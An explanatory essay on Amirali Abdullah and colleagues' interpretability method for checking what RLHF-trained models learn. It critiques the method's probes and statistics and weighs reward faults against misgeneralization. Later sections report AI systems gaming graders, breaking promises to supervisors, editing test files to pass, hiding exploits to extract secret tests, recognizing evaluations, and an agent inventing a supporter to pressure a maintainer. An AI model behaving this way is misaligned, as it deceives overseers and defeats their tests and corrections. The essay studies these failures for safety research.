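# Amirali Abdullah's case for interpretability as a check on RLHF alignment

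## Why the authors doubt that high reward shows learned preferences

Amirali Abdullah, who also publishes as Amir Abdullah, works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. He, Luke Marks and colleagues at Apart Research, an AI safety organization, argue that a language model can score well in a late stage of its training without having learned the human preferences behind the scores. They think researchers could detect this by examining the model's internal activity. They first tried the idea in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. A preprint followed, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), which they rewrote in February 2024. The final version, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

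Marks, Abdullah and Fazl Barez contributed equally to that paper. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, Abdullah lists his interests as mechanistic interpretability, high-dimensional geometry and persona role playing. He, Marks and their co-author Clement Neo later worked with Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) on *TinySQL*, a dataset of database queries for testing interpretability methods. The texts that make the case about training are all joint work, so "the authors" here means the group, not Abdullah alone.

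### The training and the tools

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer takes a base model, which has learned to continue text, and trains it further towards outputs that people rate highly. People cannot rate millions of outputs, so developers usually collect a limited set of human comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the outputs.

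Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses those scores to train the language model. The language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in small, capped steps. Training usually also penalizes the language model for drifting away from the base model's outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The authors use both methods and call both RLHF.

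Training changes the model's weights and, through them, its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. Interpretability researchers search the activations for features, which are directions that correspond to something a person can name, such as negative sentiment. Single neurons rarely match single features. A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works well as long as few features are active at once. This is called superposition, and it makes raw activations hard to read.

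A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo some of the packing. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of $W_D$ are the candidate features. Training minimizes, on average over many activation vectors,

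$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from only a few features. $α$ sets the weight of this penalty. If it is too low, the features stay tangled, and if it is too high, the rebuilt vector loses information.

A probe is often just a linear model that predicts some property of the text from activations. If a probe can predict sentiment, the activations carry information about sentiment, although the language model may or may not use it. The authors use the probe to measure and the SAE to make the results easier to interpret, since a probe on SAE outputs can identify features that have descriptions. Marks and colleagues say that probes on raw activations would still support their main claims.

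### The argument

No one version contains the whole argument. Assembled from the successive texts, it goes like this.

1. Many different fine-tuned models can reach the same reward. Marks and colleagues say so in the February 2024 draft.
2. A high score therefore cannot show which of those models training has produced. The same draft contrasts models that are only superficially aligned with models that have internalized the reward model.
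3. Getting a wrong one costs more as models become more capable and developers deploy them more widely. This is in the NeurIPS text.
4. A model may look more aligned than it is, so its outputs can mislead the people checking it. This worry is most prominent in the 2023 draft of the paper.
5. Whatever separates the good models from the bad ones must lie in what training changed inside them. The February 2024 draft locates the change in the model's parameters, and the NeurIPS text locates it in the activations.
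6. Developers should measure those internal changes, put them in terms a person can understand, and compare them with the feedback. Every version is an attempt at some part of this.

That equal reward is compatible with different models is hard to dispute once one looks at the quantity PPO maximizes. Marks and colleagues write it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\mathrm{Reward}(\tau)]$$

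which is the average reward over the texts $τ$ that a model with parameters $θ$ produces. An average throws away nearly everything. Two models can tie because they write the same texts by different internal routes, or because they write different texts that happen to earn the same. In the authors' main task the reward adds up the sentiment ratings of the words in a film review, so a thoughtful, warm review and a string of compliments could come out level. The average also runs only over texts that begin from the training prompts. It says nothing about what either model would write elsewhere.

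Earlier work gives some reason to suspect that trained systems pick up odd versions of a reward. Marks and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell, who examined reward functions learned by agents in Atari games and simple grid worlds and found that the functions tended to rely on accidental details of the environment. But the study did not involve language models, and Marks and colleagues knew of no general method for examining what a language model learns in RLHF in the same way.

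Even a reader who accepts all this could object that testing more prompts is enough, because if two models differ in a way that matters, some prompt must make them write different things. The authors' best answer is that a model may look more aligned than it is. If it behaves well whenever it is examined, more examination of the same sort will not help much. However, the NeurIPS text contains little about deceptive appearance. Without that argument, the case for looking inside the model is that the revealing prompt may be hard to find and the activations might expose the problem sooner. This practical argument is weaker, but it doesn't assume that models hide things.

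The claim that the difference must lie inside the model is safe if it means only that the weights differ, because models fine-tuned from the same base model can differ only through their training. It is less obvious that training produces anything comparable to a reward. RLHF might change how a model phrases things without creating anything that works like an estimate of a text's quality. The authors treat the existence of such an estimate as a hypothesis to test. If a model has learned the feedback accurately, they expect its activations to show consistent patterns for outputs that would have received similar feedback, so a probe should be able to recover the feedback from the activations.

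### Preferences, data, reward and what the model learned

The word "preferences" covers more than one thing in these papers, and the argument is easier to judge with four things kept apart:

- what people want from the model;
- the feedback data, meaning the ratings or comparisons that people actually gave;
- the reward model, or whatever other function scores the outputs;
- what the fine-tuned model learned.

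Information about human preferences can be lost at each step of RLHF. Annotators may rate quickly or reward flattery. The reward model can misjudge outputs unlike those it was trained on. The language model can learn something other than what the reward model scores.

In the forum post, Marks and colleagues use "reward model" both for the model that gives scores and for what the language model has learned, which makes the two easy to confuse. The February 2024 draft is much clearer. It calls what the language model has learned the "implicit reward model" and compares it with the reward model used in RLHF. The authors put both in the same format, a score for each word, so they could compare them directly, but the comparison does not include what people want.

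In the NeurIPS paper, Marks and colleagues ask a bigger question: "Can we measure and interpret the divergences between LFPs and human preferences?" (LFPs are learned feedback patterns, their final name for what the model learned.) But they measure the gap between a probe's predictions and the feedback used in training. Their opening example conflates the two. In it, the dataset labels the word "precious" as positive, but a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations predicts negative sentiment. They call this a divergence from the preferences underlying the data, though the example contains only a label. They add that the output "would receive negative feedback according to the true preferences", which is hard to reconcile with the positive label.

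In the sentiment task, conflating the data with the reward does little harm because the two are nearly the same. Ten people rated each word from −4 to +4, and each word contributes its average rating to the reward, after some rescaling. But an annotator who rated "great" highly was not asking for reviews with "great" in every line, so a model could learn the word list perfectly, show no divergence, and still write reviews that nobody wants.

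For another task, the authors trained several models with DPO on a dataset in which the preferred response is the more toxic one. They call learned feedback patterns accurate if they match the feedback, so if one of these models has accurate patterns, it has learned toxicity well. Their method can't determine whether the feedback was worth learning.

### How the claim changed between versions

"Implicit reward model" suggests that the language model contains a working copy of a scoring function. "Learned feedback pattern" implies less, and it suits the NeurIPS experiments better because they include DPO, which has no separate reward model for the language model to copy. The authors do not give this as their reason for changing the term.

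The formal definition also changed. For an input $X$, let $H(X, θ)$ be the activations of a fine-tuned model with parameters $θ$. Marks and colleagues define the model's learned feedback patterns as the differences in $H(X, θ)$ that training caused and that improve the outputs under the fine-tuning loss. A researcher can compare activations word by word, which is much harder to do with a change in millions of weights.

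The clause about doing better is awkward, however, because it covers only changes that helped the model score, whereas the original fear concerns whatever else the model might have learned. Under a strict reading, a change that made the model treat "precious" as negative, and so avoid a word that earns reward, would not be a learned feedback pattern. The authors partly allow for this by calling these patterns "a major component" of what the model learned about the feedback. In practice, they use the term loosely for whatever the probe detects.

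The list of dangers also got shorter. The 2023 draft cited specification gaming (meeting the literal objective but missing its purpose), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and models that deceptively appear aligned. By February 2024 the emphasis was on distinguishing superficial alignment from real alignment. The NeurIPS text names only two risks, manipulation of users' preferences and catastrophic outcomes as models approach human capabilities. For manipulation it cites a 2013 study of recommender systems, and for catastrophe a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Neither is evidence about language models after RLHF, so the paper's account of the danger serves as a statement of motive.

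Much of what the authors fear is misgeneralization, although the NeurIPS paper does not use the word. A model misgeneralizes when it learns something that fits the reward in training but departs from the intent in new situations. Two models that earn equal reward but differ internally are worrying because they agree in the situations covered by training but may behave differently in others.

Divergence also includes incomplete learning, however. A small model that has rarely seen the word "precious" may not have learned that it is positive, and a probe would register the same kind of gap. Measuring divergence would miss reward misspecification, a kind of failure that many people worry about more, because a model that has faithfully learned a faulty reward will show no gap.

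The authors make modest claims for the method, which they want to "inform developers of when intervention is necessary". They do not specify how large a divergence should trigger an intervention or what the developer should then do, and they do not claim that a low divergence proves a model is safe. In the forum post, Marks and colleagues conceded that their data could not show that the model had "properly internalized the reward model". The NeurIPS paper acknowledges that the method identifies features associated with the feedback without explaining how those features work together.

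In the February 2024 draft, Marks and colleagues warn that the measurement depends heavily on how well the SAE and the probe perform. When a probe's predictions disagree with the feedback, the language model may have learned the wrong thing, or it may have learned the right thing and the probe's predictions may be inaccurate.

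## Whether the authors' own measurements reveal a divergence

The authors tried twice to measure what training had taught their models. In 2023 they had GPT-4 describe SAE features and checked how much the descriptions mentioned sentiment. In 2024 they trained probes to recover the feedback. Most of the work used one task, in which a small language model continues the opening of a film review and earns more reward for a positive continuation.

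### The word-list reward

The word ratings behind the reward came from a published list called VADER. With $V(w)$ as a word's average rating, Marks and colleagues scored a text $s$ as

$$\mathrm{Reward}(s) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{w \in s} V(w),\ -10,\ +10\right)$$

"Great" has a rating of 3.1, and each use adds a fifth of that, 0.62, to the reward. The experimenters clip the total to between −10 and +10 because PPO training collapsed without a limit. This reward is a crude substitute for human feedback, but the experimenters know the value assigned to every word, so they can check anything they extract from the model against those values.

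### Counting sentiment words in feature descriptions

In the 2023 study, the authors found the five layers whose weights had changed most in training. For each of these layers in the base and fine-tuned models, they trained two SAEs of different sizes and kept the features that appeared in both SAEs, since these are less likely to be an accident of one SAE. GPT-4 then described the 30 best-matched features in each layer based on texts that activated them, and the authors summed the absolute VADER values of the descriptions.

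In the forum post, Marks and colleagues reported that the total rose in all three models they tried. It went from 58.1 to 90.9 in Pythia-70m, from 43.4 to 68.1 in Pythia-160m and from 58.5 to 80.6 in Pythia-410m. (Pythia is a family of small open models, and the numbers in the names give their size in millions of parameters.)

An absolute score counts negative words as much as positive ones. A feature described as detecting disgust adds to the total just as one described as detecting delight does, so a model trained to write harshly negative reviews might have scored equally well. The total also depends on GPT-4's phrasing. VADER rates "like" at +1.5, so a description containing "words like" could gain points regardless of what the feature did. The authors said the metric could be "fairly primitive", partly because it ignores how strongly each feature is active.

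In *Beyond Training Objectives*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement with three samples per model and compared the results with what the models wrote. The comparison is more encouraging than the raw scores. GPT-Neo-125m, another small open model, had the smallest rise in both its feature score and the sentiment of its completions, about 10% each. Pythia-70m had the largest rise in both. But both scores were absolute, so the results from the four models suggest that training made sentiment more prominent in the models' features and completions, without showing whether it became more positive or more negative.

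The authors also trained a separate copy of Pythia-70m with a different reward, the output of the sentiment classifier DistilBERT. Of 50 features in that model, GPT-4 described 21 as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the base model. Even if both sets were random samples, a difference of that size could well be due to chance. The authors also doubted the 13, because a base model is unlikely to devote a quarter of its features to film opinions. They had drawn the activations from film reviews, so GPT-4 could easily have mislabeled a general negative-sentiment feature as one about negative film reviews. They were referring to these counts when they conceded that internalization of the reward "cannot be shown".

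The counts couldn't have revealed a divergence either, because nobody knows how many film-opinion features a model should have if it has learned the reward perfectly.

### Predicting the value of each word

The 2024 study fixed that problem by extracting a number for each word and comparing it with the word's VADER rating.

1. The authors again chose the five layers that had changed most. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so there they left out one.
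2. They recorded activations from the feed-forward part of each chosen layer, passed them through that layer's SAE, and joined the five lists of feature strengths into one long vector, $a$.
3. They built triples of texts that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". In the February 2024 version there were 6,602 of these. The authors cut film reviews off at the first positive word, and GPT-3.5 supplied the neutral and negative replacements.
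4. They measured how far the positive and negative words moved the vector from its neutral position, and put a minus sign in front of the negative word's distance:

$$\Delta_+ = \lVert a_{\text{great}} - a_{\text{okay}} \rVert_2, \qquad \Delta_- = -\lVert a_{\text{awful}} - a_{\text{okay}} \rVert_2$$

5. They rescaled these numbers to the range of the reward and trained a linear probe to predict them from $a$.
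6. They compared the probe's predictions for VADER words with the VADER ratings.

A distance can't be negative, so the minus sign in step 4 comes from the experimenters, who already know which word is bad. The language model contributes only the size of the label.

The size of the distance between activations is a doubtful measure of sentiment. "Great" and "okay" differ in tone, but also in how common they are and in what usually follows them, all of which affect the distance. Marks and colleagues reply that in a large and varied dataset only the contrasted property will fit the labels consistently. That is a good answer for the sign, which the experimenters made consistent, but a weaker one for the size. If rare words produce unusual activations, they will be far from "okay" in every triple, and more data will not remove the effect.

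This measurement is also somewhat circular, because the authors used VADER to decide which words counted as positive when they built the triples, and then used it as the answer key. In the February 2024 version, Marks and colleagues admitted that the reward model might contaminate the labels in this way.

### What the probes recovered

The authors compared the two sets of values with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the probe and VADER put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the two agree on the order of a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs. The authors also checked how often the prediction had the correct sign.

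| Model | Tau | p-value | Pairs in the right order | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 52% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 55% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 51% | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Marks and colleagues call the result for Pythia-160m "strongly significant". The p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this large, but the correlation is tiny, with 55% of pairs in the right order where guessing would give 50%. The result also doesn't show that Pythia-160m learned the list better than the other models. The p-values imply a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 on each tau, so the gaps between the models could be noise.

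The authors ran another test on negative words only, which is cleaner because the sign they supplied is the same for every word and cannot help with the ordering. Tau was 0.02 for Pythia-70m (p = 0.73), 0.104 for Pythia-160m (p = 0.081) and 0.097 for GPT-Neo-125m (p = 0.078). In the February 2024 version they described two of these correlations as significant, but none is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

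Sign agreement looks much better, but it is hard to reconcile with the tau values. If half the test words were positive and half negative, signs this accurate would give a tau of about 0.3 even if the words within each half were in random order. A tau of 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m would require nearly all the test words to share one sign, or the two measurements to cover different words. The authors mention their training data was highly imbalanced but do not address the conflict.

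They offer two explanations for the low correlations. The first is that a linear probe reading five layers may be unable to recover such fine-grained rewards, even if the language model has learned the list closely. The second is that the language model didn't learn the fine differences between rewards. To support the second explanation, they plot the probe's error for each word in Pythia-160m against how often the fine-tuned model writes the word, and the errors are larger for rarer words. The explanation is plausible, because a model gets little feedback on words it seldom writes. But the SAEs and the probe may also have seen fewer examples of rare words, which would produce the same plot. Only the second explanation involves a divergence, and the data don't show that it is more likely than the first.

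### The word "precious"

The authors' opening example of a divergence has the same problem. VADER rates "precious" at 2.7, so each use adds 0.54 to the reward. The probe predicted −0.81, which would be a small penalty. This prediction comes from the GPT-Neo-125m probe, whose correlation with VADER is indistinguishable from zero. Such a probe will get many words wrong whatever the language model has learned. The probe also predicted +1.7 for "reluctantly", whose true value is −0.4.

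Other positive words share part of the error on "precious". Marks and colleagues list it with ten other words, five of them positive, and the probe scored all five too low, by 1.6 points on average. "Great", for example, got 1.0 instead of 3.1. Adding 1.6 points to the score for "precious" would raise it to about +0.7, which is low for its rating but no longer negative.

The language model might also have a reasonable basis for giving "precious" a negative value. Critics use the word as an insult for films they find affected, but a word list gives each word one value for all its uses. If the base model had learned that usage and RLHF had not changed it, the probe would be detecting something real that the feedback had not produced.

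### Near-perfect accuracy on helpfulness and toxicity

The probes did far better on two other tasks, for which the authors used DPO to train the same three models and Google's larger Gemma-2b. One task rewarded helpful and harmless answers, using human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, and the other rewarded toxic answers. On both tasks, the probes only had to classify activations as positive or negative. They were right at least 99.9% of the time on the helpfulness task and at least 99.8% on the toxicity task. The authors take this as evidence that their probes can recover feedback when it is coarse enough.

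The design of the test suggests a simpler explanation. The authors had Meta's LLaMA-3-8b grade texts from the Anthropic data for toxicity, dangerousness and bias, then used the grades to generate positive, neutral and negative rewrites. For the toxicity task, they swapped the positive and negative labels. Swapping the labels doesn't make the two classes harder to tell apart, so a probe that separates toxic from harmless text would do well on both tasks even if training had changed nothing. The rewrites also leave out helpfulness, which was half the purpose of the Anthropic data.

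The two classes were very easy to separate. In GPT-Neo-125m, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the probe's inputs, and the classes differed mainly along that direction. Marks and colleagues read this as structure that the probe could use. But a base model probably has similar structure, because predicting ordinary text already requires telling abuse from politeness.

The final paper reports no probe on a base model, which is its most serious omission. Learned feedback patterns are differences that fine-tuning caused, so a probe on the fine-tuned model alone cannot isolate them. The cruder 2023 study did include the base model.

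### Evidence from individual features

The authors also checked whether the probes rely on sensible features. They used GPT-4 to select features whose descriptions seemed relevant to the film-review task. When the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, these features were active 2.1 times as often as the average feature in Pythia-70m, 4.8 times as often in Pythia-160m and 3.3 times as often in GPT-Neo-125m. This supports the claim that the probes respond to sentiment. But the authors give no matching figures for neutral or negative inputs, so the selected features might simply be active more often on film reviews of every kind.

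GPT-4's descriptions were at least better than chance. Two of the authors took a test in which they saw the texts that most activated a feature and had to find its description among four. They chose GPT-4's description 67.5% and 70% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The authors then set the selected features to zero and measured the average reward of 1,000 completions. Only this part of the study intervenes on the model's activations, so it could show that the features affect what the model writes. Marks and colleagues gave the base models' rewards in the February 2024 version, so the drop in reward can be expressed as a share of the gain from training.

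| Model | Base model | After RLHF | With features removed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.26 | 2.07 | 1.96 | 6% |
| Pythia-160m | −0.27 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 12% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.68 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

Most of the gain remained in every model. Other features may produce it, or the model may compensate when some are removed. The authors report no comparison with removing randomly chosen features, so even the 12% might reflect general damage to the model.

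### Separating the model's errors from the probe's

The easiest control is to run the same procedure on the base model, with the same triples. If the probe recovers sentiment equally well there, it is mostly detecting what the model learned before RLHF. If "precious" comes out negative there too, RLHF did not create the error, though it may have failed to correct it.

For single words, the model's own probabilities offer a second check. If $\beta$ is the weight of PPO's penalty for drifting from the base model, ideal training produces a model that writes a completion $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

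$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\mathrm{Reward}(x, y)/\beta}$$

Replacing "precious" in a review with a word rated zero lowers the reward by 0.54. The authors list a penalty weight of 0.5, and if it stayed fixed, ideal training would multiply the odds of the "precious" version over the other by $e^{0.54/0.5}$, or about 2.9. Real training stops short of the ideal, so "precious" should be compared with other words of similar value. If its odds rose as much as theirs did, the model learned that the word earns reward, and the negative prediction is probably the probe's mistake. If its odds hardly moved, the model probably didn't learn this.

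A stronger control would create a divergence deliberately. A researcher could train one model on the VADER list and another on a copy with the signs of a hundred words reversed, then check the outputs to confirm that the second model had learned the reversals. A good probe should show that the models differ only on those hundred words. The researcher would have to train the probe only on words with the same value in both lists, because otherwise the labels would supply the signs the probe is supposed to discover.

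## Whether the fault lies in the reward or in what the model learns from it

If those controls worked and a probe could measure exactly how far a model had diverged from its training feedback, the usefulness of that measurement would depend on whether RLHF usually goes wrong in the reward or in what the model learns from it.

Two older experiments with game-playing agents illustrate the two kinds of fault. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from 2016, an agent steering a racing boat earned points for hitting targets, so it learned to circle and hit the same few instead of finishing the race. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing and needed a new scoring rule. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall another agent, which was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. It needed more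 varied levels, because in training the coin lay at the right-hand end of each level and both habits earned the same reward.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides RLHF's problems into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the language model trained with it. It also separates problems that better practice could fix from "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. Marks and Abdullah's group worry mainly about the language model. Others think the problems start earlier, in the feedback or the reward model, or that ordinary improvements can fix them all.

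### Faults in the reward

The case for inspecting the reward first is that a flaw in it can reach every model a developer trains on it, and more effective training makes the result worse. Developers also have good reason to expect flaws. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also describe a robotic hand that learned to move between the raters and the object it was supposed to grasp, because raters watching on a flat screen couldn't tell this from grasping.

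Sparse autoencoders can help find such flaws. Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used them on a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same Anthropic comparisons that Marks and colleagues used for their helpfulness task. He estimated how much each feature affected the reward, then tested the most promising ones by removing them. URLs, repeated text and "I don't know" all lowered the score. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored below a yo mama joke. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, and so did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong." Removing the responsible features usually eliminated only part of the difference in score, so other features must matter too.

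The training data explain some of this. A commenter counted 940 comparisons in which only the rejected response contained a web address and 199 in which only the preferred one did. For "I don't know" the counts were 230 and 165, a much weaker pattern than the very low score suggests. The commenter also noted that the hand-written test answers were unlike ordinary chatbot output, so the reward model might judge normal responses more sensibly.

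In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analyzed the comparisons in seven datasets directly, without using a reward model. They trained an SAE on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. A language model described the features, and they used a regression to estimate how each one affected a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. In the Anthropic data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered that chance by 14 percentage points. This agrees with what Riggs found in the reward model.

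The datasets also contradict each other. Anthropic's annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, whereas on LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of those refusals were correct, and the winning response was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities held up. They advertise this 37-point safety gain, but they measured it in a reward model and did not train a chatbot to see whether it carried over.

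Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that is easier to inspect from the start. It converts the activations at the end of a response into SAE feature strengths $z_i$ and computes

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

A developer can see which features contributed to a score, and can change a weight $w_i$ without affecting the scores of responses in which that feature is inactive. Adjusting a few safety features shifted the rewards on the targeted data and left the rest almost unchanged. However, Zhang and colleagues train the layers beneath the SAE while keeping the SAE fixed, so the features may be less clean than when the SAE was trained. They write the feature descriptions after this training, so the labels are not out of date.

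None of this work examines a language model after RLHF. A reward model may give "Thank you. No problem!" a high score, but PPO can only reinforce the phrase if the language model writes it during training. Inspecting the reward model therefore shows which bad behaviors training could have reinforced, but someone still has to check which ones the language model learned.

### Learning the wrong thing from a sound reward

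A model can learn the wrong thing from reasonable feedback. In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, mentioning environmental sustainability cut a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, and hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The annotators judged those responses reasonably, but a model trained on their votes could learn to avoid the subject even when somebody asks about it. The reward model also learns from the votes, so it can make this mistake before it is used to train the language model.

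Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated the more worrying possibility that a model learns to do whatever it expects will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows those intentions, and more training of the same kind cannot separate the two.

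The experimenters fine-tuned two copies of the model to believe that its grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. The first copy trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership demands honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI model behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The experimenters then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only with a certain file-editing tool, and made them promise a supervisor not to use it.

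The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, as one would expect if the model already held that belief.

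The experimenters found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the grader's supposed preference gained influence relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set those three against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. On some tasks, though, the increase in the grader's influence was small or uncertain.

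I trust these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but I have some reservations about what they imply for RLHF. They come from a single run and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The run was also meant to improve capabilities and used automatic grading, whereas RLHF uses human preferences. Højmark and colleagues also don't show that the original reward was sound. If o3 could sometimes cheat on its coding tests and get full marks, the reward itself trained it to attend to the grader.

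Another of their experiments shows how the two kinds of fault can combine. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks with a plainly faulty reward, since the models could pass by editing the test files. Both models learned more than this trick. When Højmark and colleagues ran their coding-style test, the models had also become more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences about style, which had nothing to do with editing tests. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

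A reward-seeking model would look like a success by Marks and Abdullah's measure, because if it predicts its grader well, a probe could recover the feedback very accurately from its activations. Their broader idea of looking inside the model works better. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. Those researchers were looking for representations of the grader rather than agreement with the feedback.

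### A dispute over misleading answers

It can be hard to tell which kind of fault produced a result. In a 2025 paper, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary RLHF had made language models' answers more convincing to people but not correct more often. In one task, the models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers.

Critics who reran part of this experiment found that the code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before passing them to the language model, and that the reward model received none of the story text. As a result, the language model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When the critics supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

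Their rerun doesn't fully explain the original result. When they put the cuts back into their new setup, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so some of the difference must come from the newer model or their other changes. They also did not repeat the tests with human judges. Wen replied that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because real evaluators often have no time to check long sources. That may be a fair model of hurried evaluators, but it places the fault in the reward. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to mislead from the feedback of people who had read the story.

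### Whether better feedback and testing are enough

A defender of RLHF can accept most of this evidence and still argue that developers can find a fault, repair the reward, retrain the model and test it again. Several of the faults above were easy to repair. Reversing 1,000 labels greatly improved a reward model's safety judgments, and moving the coin around during training would teach an agent to look for it. Casper and colleagues class many problems with human feedback as fixable within RLHF, including careless ratings and unrepresentative raters. On this view, misgeneralization is a reason to test models in more varied situations, and activation probes are at most one more test.

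This seems right for mistakes that people can recognize, but it is less convincing for those they can't. Casper and colleagues list as a fundamental problem that people cannot evaluate difficult work well and that models can exploit this. Reward-seeking is a problem for the testing and correction half of the cycle. If developers punish a reward-seeker for breaking promises in a test, it may learn only that this kind of test rewards honesty.

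Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, partly agrees with each side. According to a November 2026 interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

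Christiano was blunter in a series of public lectures in Toronto that month, where he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. Field also writes that AI systems are learning to game the grading process as they become more complex, but doesn't quote Christiano saying so. Christiano's example was a safety test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a supporter to put pressure on the maintainer. This deception is alarming, but the example doesn't show whether a bad reward or bad generalization caused it.

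Højmark and colleagues cite an example closer to the claim about grading. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also warned that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. If so, the defender's cycle of testing and repair becomes less reliable as models improve, although nobody has measured how quickly.

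### Telling the two failures apart

The comparison that Marks and colleagues make, between what a model learned and its training feedback, answers only one of two necessary questions.

| What happened | Does the model match the feedback? | Does the feedback match careful human judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Good reward, learned well | Yes | Yes |
| Bad reward, learned well | Yes | No |
| Good reward, learned badly | No | Yes |
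| Bad reward, learned badly | No | No |

The top two rows look identical if you have only the middle column, as with the models trained on toxic text, and a more accurate probe would not separate the two rows.

The bottom two rows also look identical, so a divergence from the feedback is not always bad. If a developer trained a chatbot on the LMArena votes and it still refused dangerous requests, most people would welcome the divergence.

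To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs situations in which the reward and the intention might disagree, including some unlike the training prompts. For each, the researcher would collect the model's response, a score from the original reward, and a judgment from people with more time and information than the original raters. If these judges prefer the answer that the reward scores highest, but the model reliably gives another, the fault lies in what the model learned. If the judges prefer a different answer and the model gives the highest-scoring one, the reward is more likely at fault. The coin agent would fail in the first way on a level with the coin on the left, because reaching the coin would still earn the reward. The boat would fail in the second way on its usual course.

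A reward-seeker could still spoil this test by recognizing it and giving the answer the careful judges would like. The researcher would then have to change the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or find evidence in its activations that it was responding to the test.

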